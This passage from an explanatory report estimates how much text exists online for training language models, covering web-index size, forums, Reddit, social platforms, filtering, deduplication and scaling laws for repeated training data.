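| Central estimate | 250 billion | 440 trillion |
| Result counts from Google's web page instead of the API | 125 billion | 220 trillion |
| The lawyer's figure for 2020 | 400 billion | 700 trillion |
| English is 45% of the sample but 20% of the index | 560 billion | 980 trillion |
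| English-only sample, English is 45% of the index | 560 billion | 980 trillion |
| English-only sample, English is 20% of the index | 1,250 billion | 2,190 trillion |

All but the last of the alternative estimates are within the published interval, and the last is only slightly above it. More of the alternatives raise the central estimate than lower it. As a check, Villalobos and colleagues also estimated all text online from the number of internet users. Their result, 3,100 trillion tokens, is an upper limit for the indexed web, and every row is below it.

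The estimate of text per page is also uncertain, because it treats Common Crawl as a representative sample. Common Crawl aims to be one, but the evidence from its own engineers is mixed. In *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano (2026) analysed 51 crawls from 2020 to 2025 and could not explain them as repeated random draws from one uniform population. The data fitted much better on the assumption that about 40 percent of web domains form a stable core that every crawl visits, while the rest appear in only some crawls. The core pages are mostly on well-linked sites, and if they are longer than average, the estimate of 7,000 bytes per page is too high for the web as a whole.

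### Why the index seemed not to grow

Nine years of daily estimates of the indexed web's size showed no upward trend, even though the number of internet users kept rising over roughly the same period. Wikipedia's page count was growing by 2.6 percent a year, and global internet traffic grew by 24 percent in 2016. Villalobos and colleagues call the lack of growth in the estimates counterintuitive and offer several explanations.

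One possible explanation is link rot, the loss of pages when owners delete them, reorganise a site or let it lapse. Most of the cited studies found that between 2 and 16 percent of links break each year. At that rate, an index of 250 billion pages would lose 5 to 40 billion a year, and it would stay the same size if as many new pages were added. This is possible, but creation and loss would have to match for nine years for no obvious reason.

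Google may also have kept the index at a fixed size to limit its costs, and the evidence for this is more direct. The number of addresses Google knew of more than quadrupled between 2013 and 2016, but the index estimates did not rise comparably. VentureBeat reported an index of 100 million gigabytes in 2013, and Google still describes it as "well over" that size. Nayak testified that a bigger index costs more and that Google can remove junk to add information without enlarging the index. He also confirmed that the number of documents had fallen for a time, which concerned Google's engineers. If a cap is the main reason, the size of the index measures how much Google is willing to store, and its history is weak evidence of how the web has grown.

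Google and Common Crawl may also have shown little growth partly because of a Western bias. Most new internet users in recent years live outside the West, and both sources may cover their pages poorly. Villalobos and colleagues did not measure how many pages are missing.

The puzzle is also less certain than it looks, because the estimates are so noisy that they could easily hide a modest trend. They sometimes changed more than twentyfold within weeks, while growth of 5 percent a year adds up to 55 percent over nine years.

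Villalobos and colleagues therefore estimate the growth rate from other evidence. They treat the 24 percent growth in traffic as an upper bound, because most traffic comes from people consuming material rather than writing it. The number of internet users is growing by 2 to 4 percent a year, which suggests a much lower rate. Replacing pages lost to link rot could require new pages at around 10 percent a year, which suggests a rate in between. A rate much higher than 10 percent would mean that the average user publishes more every year, but the number of tweets per user on Twitter had stayed roughly constant. They settle on a range of 0 to 10 percent a year.

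The top of that range confuses turnover with growth. If 10 percent of pages disappear each year and the same number are added, the live web doesn't grow at all, but an archive that keeps the old pages does. Suppose the live web loses 5 percent of its pages a year and gains 7 percent. After ten years, 100 pages have become 122, but an archive that saved every page would hold about 177. The bottom of the range is also questionable. The text on an average page has been growing by 2 to 4 percent a year, so total text would stay constant only if the number of pages fell.

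If the stock was 510 trillion tokens in 2024 and grew by 0 to 10 percent a year, it would be between 510 and 617 trillion in 2026. The growth rate chosen hardly affects forecasts of when text might run short. After a decade, growth of 20 percent a year would make the stock 2.4 times as large as growth of 10 percent would, but training datasets had been growing by that factor every year.

### Newer measurements, and the end of the old one

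Recent studies of page loss give very different rates. *The Ephemeral Web and the Case for Proactive Archiving* (2026) cites the Pew Research Center's finding that 38 percent of the pages that existed in 2013 were inaccessible by October 2023. At a constant rate, that is a loss of 4.7 percent a year, near the lower end of the older range. Paris, Paris and Baumann (2026), in *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections*, found a turnover of 27 percent a year on the websites of German universities, well above the top of that range. Half of all pages would be gone after 14 years at the first rate and after 2.2 years at the second.

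The two studies count different things. Turnover includes pages that a university moves to a new address, although their text is still online, and pages that the crawler can no longer reach by following links. The Pew figure is therefore a better guide to how much text disappears, and the 27 percent figure is a better measure of how quickly a list of addresses goes out of date.

The German study is also useful because its method can estimate the size of a collection without a search engine. It adapts a technique that ecologists use to count animals. If they mark 100 fish in a lake and later catch another 100, of which 20 have marks, the lake holds about 100 × 100 ÷ 20, or 500 fish. Researchers in the 1990s treated the indexes of competing search engines as the two catches, which produced the 1998 estimate of 320 million pages. A later reanalysis raised it to 788 million. Search engines tend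 to find the same well-linked pages, and the extra overlap makes the web look smaller than it is.

Paris, Paris and Baumann compared 15 crawls of the same university sites, made between 2013 and 2021. Two crawls share fewer addresses the further apart they are, because pages disappear in the meantime. If each crawl covers a share c of the reachable pages, and a share α of the pages survives each year, the expected overlap after t years is

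overlap = c × αᵗ

Fitting this to every pair of crawls gave α = 0.73 and c = 0.46. Crawls a year apart should therefore share 34 percent of their addresses, and crawls two years apart 25 percent. Extrapolating to zero years gives an overlap of 46 percent, which reflects only incomplete coverage. Each crawl stopped at about 100 million records, so the reachable part of these sites had roughly 217 million (100 million / 0.46).

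A crawl-based estimate can't simply replace the count of Google's index. It measures the pages that a given crawler could reach under its own rules, and Common Crawl's uneven coverage violates the assumption of random sampling. The analysis of the 51 Common Crawl archives also worked with whole domains, so it doesn't estimate the number of pages on the web.

But the older method will soon be unavailable. De Kunder's site stopped updating on 15 January 2025, when it could no longer retrieve data from Google automatically. Villalobos and colleagues used a Google interface that is now closed to new customers and will end on 1 January 2027, according to its documentation, *Custom Search JSON API*. Until then, existing customers get 100 free searches a day, enough for 100 pivot words. Google's *Evolving Programmable Search Engine* offers a replacement for searching up to 50 domains and asks anyone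 who needs to search the entire web to contact the company. Unless Google grants that access, outsiders will not be able to repeat the measurement behind the figure of 250 billion pages.

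## Counting source by source: forums, mailing lists, books and social platforms

An estimate that doesn't depend on Google can start from the places where people write. For each source, the calculation is

tokens = items × average tokens per item

If the published count is a rate, such as posts per day, the product must also include the number of days. Adding up the sources gives a total. This method can include private messages and other text that search engines don't list, but it misses any source that nobody thinks to count.

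### Usenet and the Linux kernel list

Usenet is a network of public discussion groups that is older than the web. *Usenet Corpus 1980–2013*, a dataset that a collector using the name OwnedByDanes released in 2025, contains 408,236,288 posts from 18,347 groups. The average post has 253 tokens, so the calculation is

408 million posts × 253 tokens ≈ 103 billion tokens

This is less than all of Usenet, because the collector left out pornography and file-sharing groups, and 97 percent of the remaining posts are in English. *Testimole-Conversational* (2026), a collection of Italian online discussions, has another 89.5 million Usenet posts with 20 billion tokens, while the larger dataset has only 743,000 Italian posts. Jozef Jarosciak, who built a separate archive, told Vice that he expected it to reach nearly 1 billion posts. At 253 tokens each, that would be about 250 billion tokens.

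Much of this text is repetition, because people on Usenet usually quote the message they are answering. Suppose ten people each add 100 tokens to a thread and quote everything before them. The archive would hold 5,500 tokens, of which 1,000 are new. Shaoul and Westbury (2013), in *A reduced redundancy USENET corpus (2005-2011)*, removed quotations and any paragraph that appeared more than twice, which shrank their collection from 30 billion words to 7 billion. OwnedByDanes kept the quotations, so the same reduction would leave about 24 billion of the 103 billion tokens.

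Linux developers review changes to the kernel, the operating system's core program, by email. Anyone can download the messages, which go back to 1998, according to *List archives on lore.kernel.org*. Wong (2020), in *message bloat over time*, counted 3.41 million messages across eight completed segments of the main list's archive. Linux Journal's *Chasing Linux Kernel Archives* quotes a similar figure, "more than 3M", for a second archive of the same list.

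Wong didn't report an average length. At Usenet's 253 tokens per message, the list would hold 0.9 billion tokens. But many kernel messages contain long stretches of code, and the file sizes suggest a higher figure. Each segment is about 1.1 gigabytes compressed, or 2,600 bytes per message. If compression shrinks the messages by a factor of three, as gzip does with Wikipedia's text, the average message is about 8,000 bytes, or 2,000 tokens. The whole list would then hold about 7 billion tokens.

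Some of those 7 billion come from technical headers that software added to the messages. The oldest segment of the archive holds 570,000 messages and the newest 313,000, though both are the same size. Konstantin Ryabitsev, who runs the archive, told Wong that the older messages came from sources that had stripped out most of these headers, while newer ones keep their routing and spam-checking data. An estimate from file sizes therefore overstates both the amount of writing and its growth.

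Thousands of other mailing lists have public archives. One archive, Gmane, held more than 130 million messages from over 20,000 lists, according to *Temporal stability in human interaction networks* (2013). Those messages would total 33 billion tokens if they matched Usenet's average message length, or 260 billion at the higher estimate of message length for the kernel list.

### Reddit

Reddit, a large American discussion site, reported over 1 billion posts and over 16 billion comments up to the end of 2023. Villalobos and colleagues took the average lengths from a sample of 3 million posts and 4.5 million comments, and found 48 tokens per post and 21 per comment. The total is

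(1 billion × 48) + (16 billion × 21) = 384 billion tokens

In 2023 Reddit users added 1.2 million posts and 7.5 million comments a day, or 79 billion tokens over the year. If they kept up that pace, the site will hold about 620 billion tokens by the end of 2026.

The lengths are less certain than the counts. Twenty-one tokens is about 17 words, while the 468 million posts from Italian web forums in *Testimole-Conversational* average 49 words. If Reddit comments also averaged 49 words, the total at the end of 2023 would have been about 1 trillion tokens.

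Threads also branch, but a model needs text in a single sequence. Meta kept only the longest chain of comments in each thread for its language model *OPT* (2022), which reduced the Reddit text by about 66 percent. The same choice would cut 384 billion tokens to about 130 billion.

| Source | Items | Tokens per item | Total tokens | Compared with the indexed web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel list (2020) | 3.4 million | 253 to 2,000 | 0.9 to 7 billion | About 0.001% or less |
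| Gmane mailing lists (2013) | 130 million | 253 to 2,000 | 33 to 260 billion | 0.006 to 0.05% |
| Usenet, mostly English | 408 million | 253 | 103 billion | 0.02% |
| Italian web forums | 468 million | 132 | 62 billion | 0.01% |
| Reddit (2023) | 17 billion | 23 | 384 billion | 0.08% |

Together these sources come to less than 0.2 percent of the estimated 510 trillion tokens on the indexed web. Adding them to that estimate would count some text twice, because search engines already list Reddit threads and many archived messages.

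Developers value forum text for its content. Forums supply only 165 gigabytes of the Common Pile, an eight-terabyte collection of openly licensed text, but Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Common Pile v0.1* that questions, answers and replies can help a model learn to hold a conversation. Companies also pay to license Reddit's data. These licences made up most of a revenue category that brought in $36 million in the last quarter of 2025, according to PPC Land.

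Mailing lists can also record why people made a decision. The final version of a kernel fix shows what changed, but in the emails reviewers explain what was wrong with earlier attempts. *Beyond Crash-to-Patch* (Bai and Zhang, 2026) linked 6,946 fixed kernel bugs to their crash reports and, for about 5,000 of them, to the email discussion. Of these bugs, 1,099 needed more than one version of the fix. Reviewers often objected that a version was incorrect or incomplete, or that it could fail when two processes ran at once.

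Bai and Zhang used this history to train a model that advises a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits programs. In tests on recent bugs, the agent produced better repairs with the model's advice than with no advice or with only a search of similar past cases. The training data was 210 megabytes, or roughly 50 million tokens, so even a small archive can be very useful for a specialised task.

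### An inventory of the world's text

A 2024 post on the blog Educating Silicon applies the same method to nearly every kind of text. The table gives the main entries and the calculations behind them.

| Source | Calculation | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Every distinct book | 180 million × 90,000 words | 21 trillion |
| Academic papers | 180 million × 4,500 words | 1 trillion |
| Patents | 13 million grants and 7.7 million applications, with an allowance for overlap | 0.2 trillion |
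| US federal court records | Over 1 billion documents × 9.1 pages × 200 words | 2.7 trillion |
| Public code | Size of The Stack v2, an existing dataset | 0.78 trillion |
| Private code | 1 to 3 trillion lines × 10 tokens | 20 trillion |
| X, formerly Twitter | 375 million posts a day × 6 words × 10 years | 11 trillion |
| Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to X | About 210 million posts a day × 38 words × 10 years | 38 trillion |
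| Facebook | 6 trillion posts × 17.5 words | 140 trillion |
| Stored instant messages | 100 billion a day × 5.85 words × 3 years × 75% stored | 650 trillion |
| Stored email | 11 billion a day × 50 words × 5 years | 1,200 trillion |

The blog's author assumes 0.75 words per token, which makes the results about 7 percent higher than the usual 0.8 would.

The sources people tend to regard as best are small. Books, papers, patents, federal court records and public code come to about 26 trillion tokens, less than a fifth of the estimate for Facebook. All the books ever published contain only 1.4 times as many tokens as Llama 3's training set of 15 trillion. Stored messages and email make up almost nine-tenths of the table's total.

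The estimate for books depends heavily on their average length. The blog assumes 120,000 tokens per book, which matches the average in a paper from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. Another paper lists 20.5 million English books with 3.4 trillion tokens, or 167,000 each. For 180 million books, the longer average gives 30 trillion tokens instead of 21 trillion. The blog's author couldn't explain the difference and kept the lower figure.

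Many of these items are public but outside the accessible pool. Google has scanned 40 million books, or about 4.8 trillion tokens, but outsiders can't download the collection. Some developers have bought printed books to scan. Anyone can get American federal court records for 10 cents a page, but a complete copy would cost around $1 billion, and a free archive has only about 1 percent of them. Many papers are behind paywalls, and most are PDFs, from which software can't always extract the text cleanly.

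The entries for private text depend on guesses about what companies keep. The blog assumes three years of stored instant messages and five years of stored email. Doubling the years of email alone would add 1,200 trillion tokens, more than twice the estimate for the entire indexed web. The number of instant messages is also a guess. The blog estimates that people receive about 200 billion a day and halves this to get the number sent, because a message to a group reaches several people.

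### Checking the platform estimates

Villalobos and colleagues also estimated the size of some of these platforms, putting Facebook at about 100 trillion tokens, compared with the blog's 140 trillion, and Twitter at 17 trillion, compared with 11 trillion. The two sets of estimates seem to agree well, given how rough they are.

The Facebook estimates agree partly by luck. The blog's estimate starts from Facebook's statement that it had 2 trillion searchable posts in 2015, extrapolates to 6 trillion, and leaves out comments. Villalobos and colleagues assume that each of 3 billion users writes one post and five comments a month, which makes 0.36 trillion posts and 1.8 trillion comments over ten years. They count about a seventeenth as many posts as the blog, but they include comments and use a longer average post, which makes up much of the difference.

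Both Twitter estimates may be too low because they assume very short tweets. The official average in 2018 was 33 characters, or about six words. The blog's author doubted this after sampling his own feed, where the average was 31.6 words. At that length, his estimate would rise from 11 trillion to about 58 trillion tokens. One person's feed is a poor sample, and the platform has changed its length limits, but this uncertainty is much larger than the difference between the two estimates of 11 trillion and 17 trillion tokens.

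Multiplying out the inputs that Villalobos and colleagues state for each platform also gives different results from the ones they published.

| Platform | Stated inputs | Their product, per year | Published, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 3 billion users × 12 months × (1 post of 60 tokens + 5 comments of 26) | 6.8 trillion | 10 trillion |
| Instagram | 66,000 posts a minute × 8 to 16 tokens | 0.28 to 0.56 trillion | 0.8 trillion |
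| Twitter | 300 million users × 1.3 posts a day × 7 tokens | 1.0 trillion | 1.5 trillion |
| Reddit | 60,000 posts a day × 48 tokens + 500,000 comments a day × 21 | 0.005 trillion | 0.075 trillion |

Two of these entries contain a clear slip. One is Instagram, where Villalobos and colleagues convert 66,000 posts a minute into "about 100 million per year", but 66,000 × 60 × 24 is 95 million a day. A yearly count of 100 million would give at most 1.6 billion tokens a year, 500 times less than the published figure, so they must have used the daily count in the calculation.

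*The Pushshift Reddit Dataset* (Baumgartner, Zannettou and colleagues, 2020) reports over 500,000 posts and 5 million comments a day on Reddit by April 2019. The estimate that cites it uses a comment count ten times too low. Multiplying both counts by ten raises the result from 5 billion to 49 billion tokens a year.

After that correction, all four published figures are about 1.5 times the product of their inputs (taking the longer Instagram posts). A single mistake in converting words to tokens could explain this: multiplying by 0.8 instead of dividing by it makes the result too small by a factor of 1/0.8², or 1.56. Villalobos and colleagues make this mistake with WhatsApp messages, turning an average of 5.66 words into 4.5 tokens when the correct number is 7.1. If the stated lengths of posts and comments contain the same mistake but the yearly totals don't, the published totals are about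 right. This is only an inference from the arithmetic, but correcting the lengths would also raise the estimate for Reddit at the end of 2023 from 384 billion to 600 billion tokens, the same as their published total.

The WhatsApp mistake affects a published total. If Meta's apps carry 100 billion messages a day, the total is 165 trillion tokens a year at 4.5 tokens per message, or about 260 trillion at 7.1.

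Villalobos and colleagues estimate the amount of text on all closed platforms by dividing the text on each of these four by its share of web traffic. For Facebook, with 100 trillion tokens and 3.6 percent of traffic, this gives a total of about 3,000 trillion. The same calculation gives 1,370 trillion from Twitter, 580 trillion from Instagram and 140 trillion from Reddit. Their final estimate is 760 trillion, the geometric mean of the four totals (the fourth root of their product).

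If the stated inputs for Facebook, Twitter and Instagram are correct, and Reddit holds 384 billion tokens, the mean falls by 40 percent, to about 450 trillion. But the four starting estimates already differ by a factor of 21, and Villalobos and colleagues describe them as accurate only to an order of magnitude. Traffic is a weak guide to how much text a platform holds, since people visit some platforms mainly to look at pictures.

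The geometric mean also limits the effect of an error in one platform's count. Mistaking Instagram's daily count for a yearly one would make its entry 365 times too small, but the mean only 4.4 times too small (the fourth root of 365). The blog's total is a simple sum, so a 50 percent error in its email estimate would change the total by more than all its books, papers, code and social media combined.

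These slips hardly change forecasts of when training sets will match the stock of text. With training sets growing 2.4-fold a year, a stock 40 percent smaller would bring the date forward by about seven months.

### Estimating the total from the number of internet users

To estimate all the text online, Villalobos and colleagues assume that the average internet user writes the same amount every year, so the amount of new text depends only on how many people are online:

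total = text written in 2024 × (internet users in each year, added up ÷ internet users in 2024)

Their range for 2024, 180 to 500 trillion tokens, comes from the platform statistics. They calculate that instant messages alone account for 165 trillion, but the correct conversion gives 260 trillion.

For the number of users, they multiply the world's population by the share of people online, which they model with an S-shaped curve:

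share online = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.15 × (year − 2016)))

The curve gives 8 percent in 2000, 23 percent in 2008, 50 percent in 2016 and 77 percent in 2024. If the population had never changed, people would have written 30 percent as much in 2008 as in 2024 (23/77), and the total through 2024 would be 12.7 times the amount written in 2024. Earlier populations were smaller, which lowers the multiple. The published total is 3,100 trillion tokens (95 percent interval 1,900 to 5,200 trillion), about 10.5 times the amount written in 2024.

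The yearly amount comes to a plausible 65 to 175 words a day for each of the roughly 6.2 billion users in 2024. People speak about 16,000 words a day, according to Educating Silicon, so under the model they type about 1 percent as many words as they speak.

The total is an upper bound on the indexed web partly because it includes closed platforms and private messages. It also counts everything anyone has ever written, even though people delete posts and close accounts, and whole websites disappear. For example, ten and a half years of instant messages at 165 trillion tokens a year would be about 1,700 trillion, but the blog's author assumes that companies still store only 650 trillion.

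The model assumes that output per user is constant, so it overstates the text from earlier years if people write more now that they carry phones. If the small group online in the 1990s wrote more than today's average user, the model understates that text, but so few people were online then that the effect would be small. Villalobos and colleagues tested the model's shape on Reddit's monthly submissions and found that an exponential curve multiplied by an S-curve fitted the slowing growth better than either curve alone. This supports the shape for one platform, but it doesn't test whether the average person's output has stayed constant across the internet.

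The total can't include all email, so it is not an upper bound on everything people have written online. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that people receive about 100 trillion emails a year and that 10 percent are unique, with 50 words each. That makes 625 trillion tokens, which they compare with the stock of text on closed platforms. But this is the flow for a single year, and it already exceeds the top of their range for all text written in 2024.

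Including email at that rate would raise the accumulated total to between 8,000 and 12,000 trillion tokens. How much of that email still exists depends on how much people keep. If they kept one message in 17, as UC Berkeley estimated for 2000, email would add only about 390 trillion tokens to the 3,100 trillion. If they kept five years of email, as the blog's author assumes, it would add about 3,100 trillion, doubling the total.

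## Separating usable text from duplicates, junk and machine-written pages

The 510 trillion tokens estimated for the indexed web include duplicates, junk and, increasingly, text written by language models. Developers discard most of this before training, but they can train on what they keep more than once. Estimates of the effective stock adjust for both filtering and repetition.

### From a crawl to a dataset

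Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023) turned Common Crawl into an English dataset of about 5 trillion tokens, described in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*. They first dropped every page from a blocklist of 4.6 million domains, mostly sites with pornography, gambling or fraud. They then used a program called trafilatura to extract the main text from each page's HTML, because Common Crawl's ready-made text files still contain menus and advertisements.

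Next, a small classifier identified each page's language from short sequences of characters, and the team kept only English. Simple rules removed documents with many repeated lines, too many symbols or an abnormal length. Other rules cut single lines such as "3 likes", and the team dropped any document that lost more than 5 percent of its content this way. Finally, deduplication removed near-identical documents and any passage of more than 50 tokens that also appeared elsewhere.

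| Stage | Share removed at this stage | Left of every 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist, text extraction and language | 52% | 480 |
| Rules for documents and lines | 51% | 236 |
| Deduplication | 50% | 118 |

The first row counts documents and the others count tokens, so the final 12 percent is approximate. It also understates how much of the web is usable, because most of the text removed first is in other languages, which isn't junk. The later stages kept about a quarter of the English text and improved the results. Small models trained on equal amounts of text averaged 52.7 percent on six tests with the extracted text, 54.3 percent with text filtered by the rules, and 56.2 percent when that text was also deduplicated.

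The share lost at each step depends on the order of the steps. For the open model *Olmo 3* (2025), developers ran the rules first, which removed 76 percent of the pool, and the English filter last, which removed only another 2.5 percent. About half of Common Crawl isn't in English, so the rules must already have removed most of the text in other languages. An estimate that treats everything such rules remove as junk would therefore exclude a lot of good text.

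Deduplication needs a shortcut, because nobody can compare every pair among billions of pages. The usual one is MinHash. A hash function turns every five-word sequence in a document into a number, and the program keeps the smallest. The chance that two documents have the same smallest number equals the share of sequences they have in common, s. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, used 112 such functions in 14 groups of eight and counted two documents as duplicates if all eight numbers matched in any group. The probability of a match is

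1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

Two pages that share half their sequences have a 5 percent chance of being matched as duplicates. The chance rises to 77 percent if they share three-quarters of their sequences, and to almost 100 percent if they share nine-tenths.

Some developers add a trained classifier that scores quality. For FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb, the same team had a language model rate the educational value of 460,000 pages from 0 to 5. They then trained a classifier that needs much less computing power to predict the ratings, applied it to all of FineWeb and kept pages that scored at least 3. These pages contained 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens. A small model trained on this subset answered 37 percent of questions correctly on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams, compared with 33 percent for one trained on an equal amount of ordinary FineWeb.

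### FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens

FineWeb combines 96 crawls, many of which saved the same pages. After text extraction, language filtering and basic rules, it had 36 trillion tokens. Deduplicating each crawl separately left 20 trillion, and further rules left the published 15 trillion.

Penedo and colleagues first tried deduplicating all the crawls together, which left only 4 trillion tokens. They had not yet applied the last rules, which removed a quarter of the text in the published version. If those rules removed the same share here, about 3 trillion tokens would remain. FineWeb therefore contains 3 to 4 trillion tokens of distinct text, repeated four or five times on average.

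The team kept the copies because models trained on the fully deduplicated version did worse. To find out why, they examined a crawl from 2013. Full deduplication had kept 31 billion of its tokens and removed about 460 billion. The team removed the duplicates within the discarded text, which left 171 billion tokens, and a model trained on those beat one trained on the 31 billion. The text that had survived full deduplication contained more advertisements and incoherent lists of keywords, probably because good pages stay online for years and appear in many crawls, while much of what appears only once is junk. Keeping one copy per crawl gives the lasting pages more weight.

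One pass over FineWeb amounts to four or five epochs on its distinct text. Comparing its 15 trillion tokens with an estimate of distinct pages on the web therefore makes it look several times larger than it is. Adding an allowance for repeated training would count the repetition twice.

### How much of the web is worth training on

Villalobos and colleagues assume, with 95 percent confidence, that developers can use between 10 and 40 percent of deduplicated web text without much loss of performance. They base this range on the RefinedWeb paper and on *When Less is More*, in which Marion, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested how much of an already filtered dataset they could discard.

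Marion and colleagues scored each piece of text by its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts it, then trained new models on the highest, middle or lowest part of the ranking. The middle worked best, and keeping the middle 50 percent improved predictions of unseen text by 0.97 percent compared with using everything. Keeping the middle 30 percent improved them by 0.80 percent. These gains are small, and the models had only 124 million parameters. Every model trained on the same total number of tokens, so those with less text repeated it more. Training made 4.4 passes over the full set and about 14 over the middle 30 percent.

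The bottom of the 10 to 40 percent range appears to rest on a misreading. In a footnote, Villalobos and colleagues write that filtering had already reduced the crawl to 20 percent of its size, and that halving the remainder left 10 percent. But Marion and colleagues describe the 20 percent as a random sample, taken to save on computation. A whole crawl of 2.7 billion pages would hold almost 5 trillion tokens, and their sample had only 7.6 billion, so they must have drawn it from text they had already filtered. Villalobos and colleagues also say that RefinedWeb's filters removed around 30 percent of the data, but the RefinedWeb paper reports 51 percent.

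Correcting both errors barely changes the middle of the range. If rules keep 49 percent of the text and perplexity pruning keeps 30 to 50 percent of that, about 15 to 25 percent remains. The estimate was reasonable in 2023, although it combined two studies that used different filters.

Later work has made it harder to defend a single estimate of the usable share. Hugging Face's *FineWeb*, an online report on the dataset, describes a second version of FineWeb-Edu with a lower cut-off score and 5.4 trillion tokens. The first version keeps 9 percent of FineWeb and the second keeps 36 percent, a gap almost as wide as the whole assumed range, although the versions differ only in the cut-off. *FinerWeb-10BT* (2025) points out that filters often discard a whole document because of a few bad lines, and uses a language model to judge each line instead. This should save good text that the usual rules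 lose.

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that filtering web text helped when computing power was limited, but that with enough computing power, models trained on the whole unfiltered pool did best. Of the several filtered versions it tested, one, DCLM-Baseline, keeps only 2.1 percent of the pool, or about 7 percent of its English text. A developer with more text than it can process should choose the best of it, while one that is short of text should keep more. The usable share is likely to rise as text becomes scarce, so a fixed estimate of 10 to 40 percent may be too pessimistic for the scarcity that the forecasts describe.

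### Training on the same text again

A model learns less from each further epoch because it already predicts much of the text, and after many epochs it may memorise the wording without getting better at predicting other text. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) measured how quickly the benefit fades by training more than 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, some for as many as 1,500 epochs.

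They started from the standard scaling law for a model with N parameters trained on D tokens:

loss = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, and A, B, α and β are constants fitted to experiments. The law assumes that every token is new. To allow for repetition, Muennighoff and colleagues replaced D with a smaller number, the effective data:

D′ = U × [1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))]

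U is the number of distinct tokens, and R is the number of epochs after the first. R* determines how fast repeated text loses value, and they estimated it at about 15 from their experiments. They adjusted N in the same way for models too large for their data.

The formula gives effective data of 1.97 times the distinct text for two epochs, 3.7 times for four and 10.5 times for 16. It never gives more than 16 times, however many epochs are used. The experiments agreed with the formula for small numbers of epochs. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained four times on 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5 percent higher than one trained once on 178 billion.

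The formula fails under heavy repetition. It implies that extra epochs can be useless but never harmful, and Muennighoff and colleagues noted that it underestimated the loss of models trained for 44 epochs. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found the same problem with 200 million distinct tokens. The loss began to rise after enough epochs, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

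Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, instead count repeated tokens at full value and add a penalty. In its simplest form, the penalty is

P × R × N/U

where P is a fitted constant. Repetition therefore costs more when the model is large relative to the distinct text. They tested the two approaches by training the model that each formula predicted would be best. With 500 million distinct tokens and the larger of two computing budgets, the older formula called for 950 million parameters and seven epochs, and a fuller version of the new one for 2.2 billion parameters and three epochs. The second model had a perplexity of 17.7, compared with 19.3 for the first (lower is better). Strong weight decay, a setting that keeps a model's parameters small, cut the penalty by about 70 percent.

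*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) measured the value of repetition by comparing each repeated run with models of the same size trained once on different amounts of new text. In the second epoch, a repeated token was worth 0.87 to 1.02 new tokens. Over more epochs, the average value of repeated tokens depended on the total number of training tokens per parameter. At 300 tokens per parameter, eight epochs were worth one epoch on about 5.6 times as much distinct text, not far below the 6.6 times that the 2023 formula predicts. At five tokens per parameter, eight epochs were worth no more than one.

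They also fitted a formula for the number of epochs at which repeated tokens are worth half as much as new ones on average:

epochs = 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

The formula gives about 5 epochs at 20 tokens per parameter and 10 at 300. It explains why studies differ on whether large models can be trained on less repetition before results suffer. If the amount of distinct text stays the same, a larger model has fewer tokens per parameter, so the best number of epochs falls. In one set of experiments, it fell from about 15 to 4 as models grew from 127 million to 2 billion parameters. If the text grows with the model, the best number hardly changes. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) also found that larger datasets can be used for more epochs.

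How developers repeat the text matters too. Chai and Xiong found that training on one part of a dataset several times before moving to the next was much worse than going through the whole dataset each time. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports gains from updating the model after smaller batches and from combining documents into new sequences each epoch. The type of text may also matter. According to *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026), the developers of Microsoft's Phi-4 saw gains from up to 12 epochs on synthetic data.

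Incomplete deduplication leaves some text repeated more than the rest, and this uneven repetition can harm training. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026), repeats made up 10 percent of the training tokens and only the number of copies varied. An intermediate number of copies did the most damage, wasting about a third of the computing power in the worst case for the largest model.

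### Calculating the effective stock

Villalobos and colleagues took from the 2023 experiments that repetition could multiply the effective size of a dataset by 3 to 15. They reduced the upper figure to 5, because reaching 15 would take far more epochs than developers normally use. With the multiplier of 2 to 5 from the 2024 revision, the calculation from the middle of each range (on a logarithmic scale) is

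510 trillion × 0.2 × 3.2 ≈ 320 trillion tokens

Villalobos and colleagues estimate the effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens. They also give a figure of 400 trillion for 2028, when they expect training sets to reach that size. Either raising the bottom of the multiplier's range from 2 to 3 or four years of growth at about 5 percent a year would produce the higher figure.

The later experiments support a multiplier of this size. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters trains for five epochs on 100 trillion usable tokens. That is 500 tokens per parameter, counting repeats. Chai and Xiong's formula then gives a half-value point of about 12 epochs, so five epochs would be worth between three and five times the distinct text. But the largest models in their experiments had about 2 billion parameters, and nobody has published a test close to the scale of this example.

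If the errors in the three factors are independent and roughly log-normal, the 95 percent interval for the effective stock is about 65 to 1,600 trillion tokens. Almost three-quarters of the variance comes from uncertainty about the size of the web.

The usable share may also be too high to apply to the 510 trillion tokens, because it describes deduplicated text and that total includes duplicates, menus and other clutter. Existing datasets can be used to check it. RefinedWeb extracted 5 trillion English tokens from Common Crawl, and FineWeb contains about 3 trillion distinct ones. If English makes up 45 percent of the archive and other languages yield as much per page, the totals for all languages would be 11 and 7 trillion, or only 9 and 5 percent of the 130 trillion tokens estimated for Common Crawl.

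Applying those shares to the indexed web gives an effective stock of 80 to 140 trillion tokens. Google tries to keep duplicates and junk out of its index, so its pages may yield more usable text than Common Crawl's, and looser filters would also raise the figure. But with the filters that developers have documented, 300 trillion looks two to four times too high.

### Pages written by language models

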